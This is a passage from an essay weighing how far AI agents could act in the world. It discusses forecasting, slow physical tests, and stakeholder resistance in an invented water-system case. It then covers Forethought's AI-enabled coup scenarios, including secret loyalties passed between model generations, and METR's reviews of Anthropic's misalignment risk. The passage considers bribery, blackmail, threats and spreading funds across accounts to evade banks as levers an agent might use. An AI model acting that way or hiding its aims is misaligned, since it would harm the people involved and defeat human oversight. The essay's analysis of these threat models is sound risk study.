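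Both teams may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case greater intelligence will add little. Or the bots may be improving quickly and happened to be passing the humans that summer. The very small change between spring and summer fits the first explanation, while the bots' rapid rise from 20 points behind fits the second. A few more seasons should show which is right.

An agent choosing between plans has to predict, for example, what would happen if it paid a particular official and what would happen if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The test is about a year old, but experts at the institute think AI is still worse than the best humans at conditional questions.

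Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Companies that hire bankruptcy lawyers are much more likely to go bankrupt, but hiring one would not bankrupt a healthy company. An agent needs to know what its action would cause, and an accurate record of which events usually occur together is not enough to determine that.

Good forecasting can also make money. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, made 6% in about three months by letting its AI bet $100,000 on Kalshi, a prediction market. A developer at a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. If the developer relied on Preseen's AI, it did far better than any of Andon Labs' online businesses. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so luck probably played a large part. If every bet were fair, about one in 55,000 gamblers who started with $35 and kept betting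 until they had either $1.94 million or nothing would reach that sum by chance.

### Tests and buildings take time

Some physical processes, such as concrete setting, take time however intelligent the planner is. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that designers of physical products have always had to try something, watch it fail and change it, and that no amount of superintelligence could replace this by simulating how materials behave. That goes too far, because car makers already simulate crashes and wreck fewer real cars as a result, though they still wreck some.

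Suppose a project takes ten years, of which people spend four thinking and six building and testing. If an AI system thinks s times as fast as they do, the project takes:

4/s + 6 years

If a project takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six on work that faster thinking can't shorten, an AI that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human would cut the thinking to about a day and a half. The project would still take six years.

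In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled on the design of their Covid vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the eleven months in between went on making doses, giving them to people and waiting to see who fell ill, so a faster design process would have saved only about two days.

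Intelligence and money can shorten a series of tests, but neither makes a single test quicker. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, somebody has to wait five years or accept a less direct measure. Intelligence can reduce the number of tests needed. If a machine has 64 parts and one is faulty, an engineer who checks them one at a time will need about 32 tests on average, but six are enough if each test can cover half of the remaining parts. With money for 64 testing rigs, the engineer could check every part at once. Governments shortened the wait for Covid vaccines in a similar way, by paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked.

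Grace makes a related point about how much work large projects take. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century, worked on it. She concludes that we should not expect an AI system somewhat smarter than a person to match what a whole society of people can do.

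A company can run millions of copies of an AI system, and these might have done the physics for the Manhattan Project. But most of the people on the project built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and copies of a program could not have poured the concrete without robots or hired workers.

These delays limit how fast an agent can get something done, which might not matter to a patient agent. They matter more if the agent has to hide, because during the three years it might take to build a factory, people nearby could start asking what it is for. They matter very little if the plan needs nothing new, as when an agent swindles a pensioner over the telephone.

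### The city that can't get its pipes laid

Fukuyama describes a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He objects that people already know what a good water system looks like, and that cities lack one because so many groups have reasons to oppose it:

- Residents don't want to pay higher bills.
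- Unionised workers at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation.
- Business owners don't want anyone to dig up their streets.
- The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes.
- Armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and will use violence to protect the trade.

Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have no way of overcoming it. That conclusion doesn't follow if the machine has money, because a good water system creates benefits that the machine could share out. The table uses invented numbers for a city of 100,000 households. The system is worth $300 a year to each household and adds $200 to its bill.

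| Group | Gain or loss per year |
|---|---|
| Residents | +$10 million |
| 500 water workers who lose their jobs | −$4 million |
| Business owners | −$0.5 million |
| Water gangs | −$5 million |
| Left over | +$0.5 million |

On these figures, the residents could compensate everyone and come out slightly ahead. But any of the groups may be able to stop the project, so each has a reason to ask for more than it would lose. If every group demands 20% more than it would lose, the compensation comes to $11.4 million and the deal fails.

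Persuasion may not be enough to keep the residents' support, even though the system would leave them better off and an agent could talk to each household about its own bill. The effects of persuasion fade within months, and the bills go up years before the water improves. Paying the extra charges for the residents would cost $20 million a year. Threatening 100,000 households would be impossible to hide, and the residents could well win if they fought back. In 2000 a private company in the Bolivian city of Cochabamba raised water bills sharply. The company had the government's support, but after months of protests the government cancelled its contract.

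The workers are probably the easiest to pay, since redundancy money is normal when something closes. They would have to believe that the payments will continue after the new pipes are working and nobody needs their labour any more. An AI agent can't sign a contract guaranteeing this, so the promise has to come from the city or a company. A generous deal may also lead the bus drivers to demand the same. Threats would be foolish, because the workers run the existing pumps and could leave the city without water. Persuasion might win over those who could get jobs on the new system, but probably not the rest.

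Intelligence helps most with the business owners, because a better plan might close each street for four days instead of four weeks, leaving much less to compensate. The agent would have to persuade the owners to believe the timetable, and they would stop believing it when the first street overran. Paying the shops on one street will annoy shopkeepers around the corner who lost customers and got nothing. Threatening shopkeepers would bring newspaper coverage to what had been a complaint about roadworks.

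Bribery and blackmail can get a person to do only what that person is able to do. The finance minister can't raise taxes even if he takes a bribe. He could take the money from the schools budget, but then the education minister would become an opponent. If blackmailed, he may also resign instead of giving in. Honest argument might work better, especially if the agent could show that cleaner water would cut hospital spending. An outside loan might also work better, though the residents would eventually have to repay it.

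The gangs that sell water are the hardest obstacle. Paying them to stop gives them, and anyone else with guns, a reason to demand more payments. Hiring them to distribute water legally might work, but it would infuriate residents who have paid their prices for years. An agent could threaten to expose them, but everybody already knows what they do, and they could retaliate by shooting an engineer. Turning their customers against them is more promising, but the customers need the gangs' water until the pipes arrive.

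An agent also has to use these levers on all the groups at once, and what wins over one group can alienate another. If it tells the workers that their jobs are safe and the residents that automation will cut costs, the two groups can discover the contradiction by talking to each other. The agent could lose the residents' trust if a secret payment to the gangs became public. Intelligence helps the agent find a deal that every group could accept openly, but such a deal may not exist.

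A determined manager can sometimes overcome corruption and resistance from powerful people. When Ek Sonn Chan took over the water authority in Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, in 1993, it was losing about 72% of its water to leaks and theft. By 2008 he had cut that to about 6% by installing meters, dismissing corrupt staff, paying the others better and making powerful people pay their bills. When a general put a gun to his head over a water meter, Ek Sonn Chan left, came back with armed men and cut off the general's water.

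So Fukuyama's obstacles can be overcome, and an unusually able person made a great difference. But Ek Sonn Chan also ran the authority, had the prime minister's backing and could draw on foreign aid. An AI agent might have given him excellent advice, but this would not have helped the city if he had not wanted to take it.

### Police, banks and other people's AI

The obstacles are greater when people know about an agent and want to stop it. Threats give victims a reason to call the police, and large unexplained payments attract banks' attention. Neither the police nor the banks have to be as clever as the agent. A bank employee who notices a suspicious account can freeze it because the law and the bank give her that power. The agent could spread its money over a thousand accounts so that losing one hardly mattered, but if the same pattern of payments connects them, finding one may lead her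 to the rest.

The argument that money and leverage would let an AI agent outdo any human is weakest when the humans have AI too, and Grace argues that this is the right comparison. For example, an AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one with the image generators of late 2022. If people keep getting tools with the same abilities as the agents, the agents may never be far ahead.

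Grace accepts that agents would keep some advantages. Some abilities may not be available as tools, and an agent can keep the final goal in mind at every stage, while a tool does only its own part. Using one's own ability is also quicker than picking up a tool. Someone good at mental arithmetic will compare more prices in the supermarket than someone who needs a calculator, but nearly everyone uses a calculator for a mortgage. She therefore expects agents to have the biggest advantage in fast exchanges and a much smaller one in large, slow decisions.

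The bank employee is valuable because she can give permission to freeze the account, even if her opinions are worse than the computer's. A reader objected that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems will beat a human paired with an AI, because the human will only get in the way. Chess supports this objection. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a strong player with a computer could do better than a computer alone, but today the player adds almost nothing. However, a chess player contributes only opinions about moves, so chess doesn't show what happens when a human's permission is needed.

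Speed is the more serious difficulty. A review on Monday morning is too late to stop an agent that empties an account on Saturday night, so banks let software block payments automatically. As attacks get faster, defenders have to leave more to their own AI systems, which they then need to trust. Grace thinks this need for trust would slow the adoption of AI agents, since an employer who can't verify an agent's aims has reason to prefer a slightly less capable combination of people and tools. But if that combination is far slower, the employer may risk using the agent.

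She also questions how far greater skill would get an agent once others respond to it. If advertisements became much better, customers might soon become much harder to impress, and a superb AI prosecutor might face a superb AI defence lawyer. In such contests, whoever improves first gains a large advantage, but it shrinks greatly once everybody has caught up. This is reassuring if defenders can get the same models at about the same time, but less so if a company keeps its best model for its own use, as Anthropic was doing in July 2026.

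Grace tests the argument for AI catastrophe by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals, they can do far more than any individual, and their goals differ from most people's, so the argument seems to imply that they will take control of the future. Yet most people think corporations cause real problems but remain more or less under control. Grace notes that this may be because corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in. An employee told to falsify a safety test can refuse or tell a journalist, but a corporation of AI systems might have nobody who would do so.

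### Replacing the people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this protection from whole countries. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems and robots did these jobs, a leader could make them loyal to one person and would no longer need anybody's support. Strikes would be much less effective because the work would continue without the strikers.

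Suppose a president orders 50 officers to help close down parliament, and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 obey is about 0.5%. If 50 copies of one AI system hold the same posts, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all 50 obey is close to 90%.

The similarity of the copies could also protect people. If the developer has trained the system to refuse illegal orders, and the training works, all 50 copies will refuse such an order from the president. Forethought recommends such rules, along with buying military AI from several suppliers so that no one person directs enough of it to seize power. The rules might still fail. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushing to keep up with a rival deploys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

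People would first have to put AI systems in those posts, and they could refuse. But Forethought expects competition between countries to make them less cautious. A plotter also might not need to replace the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the others from intervening.

It also considers AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. Years later, an army might test the resulting systems, find nothing wrong and deploy them.

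In Fukuyama's city, robots that laid pipes and ran pumps would take away the workers' power to strike. The residents could still refuse to pay their bills, and the gangs would still have guns, unless the mayor also had robot police. So AI could weaken opposition that depends on withholding labour well before it could overcome other kinds of opposition.

Forethought sees most of the danger as coming from people who already have authority, such as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. They hold positions that an AI agent lacks, and with AI to do the work, they would no longer depend on people who can refuse. An AI system with hidden aims might help one of them carry out a coup and then take over from that leader. Forethought stresses that this requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers and manual workers. AI has improved enormously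 since then, but Luna still needs two clerks to run a shop in San Francisco.

### What limited the risk in 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, or pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument in October for METR, which also measures how long a task AI models can complete. Their best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July.

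Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it removed nothing and the conclusions did not change. The review did not measure how well the models could use money, blackmail or influence, but it suggests that in mid-2026 the world's safety depended mainly on what the models couldn't yet do. If so, police, banks and other people's AI have not yet had to stop an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and we know little about how well they would manage.

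Limited capabilities give only temporary protection if they keep growing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November and based on much more internal data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

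*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably because AI was doing more of the work. METR cautioned that this speedup may not hold for messier tasks, and dealing with a finance minister, a trade union and a water gang is far messier than a well-specified task.
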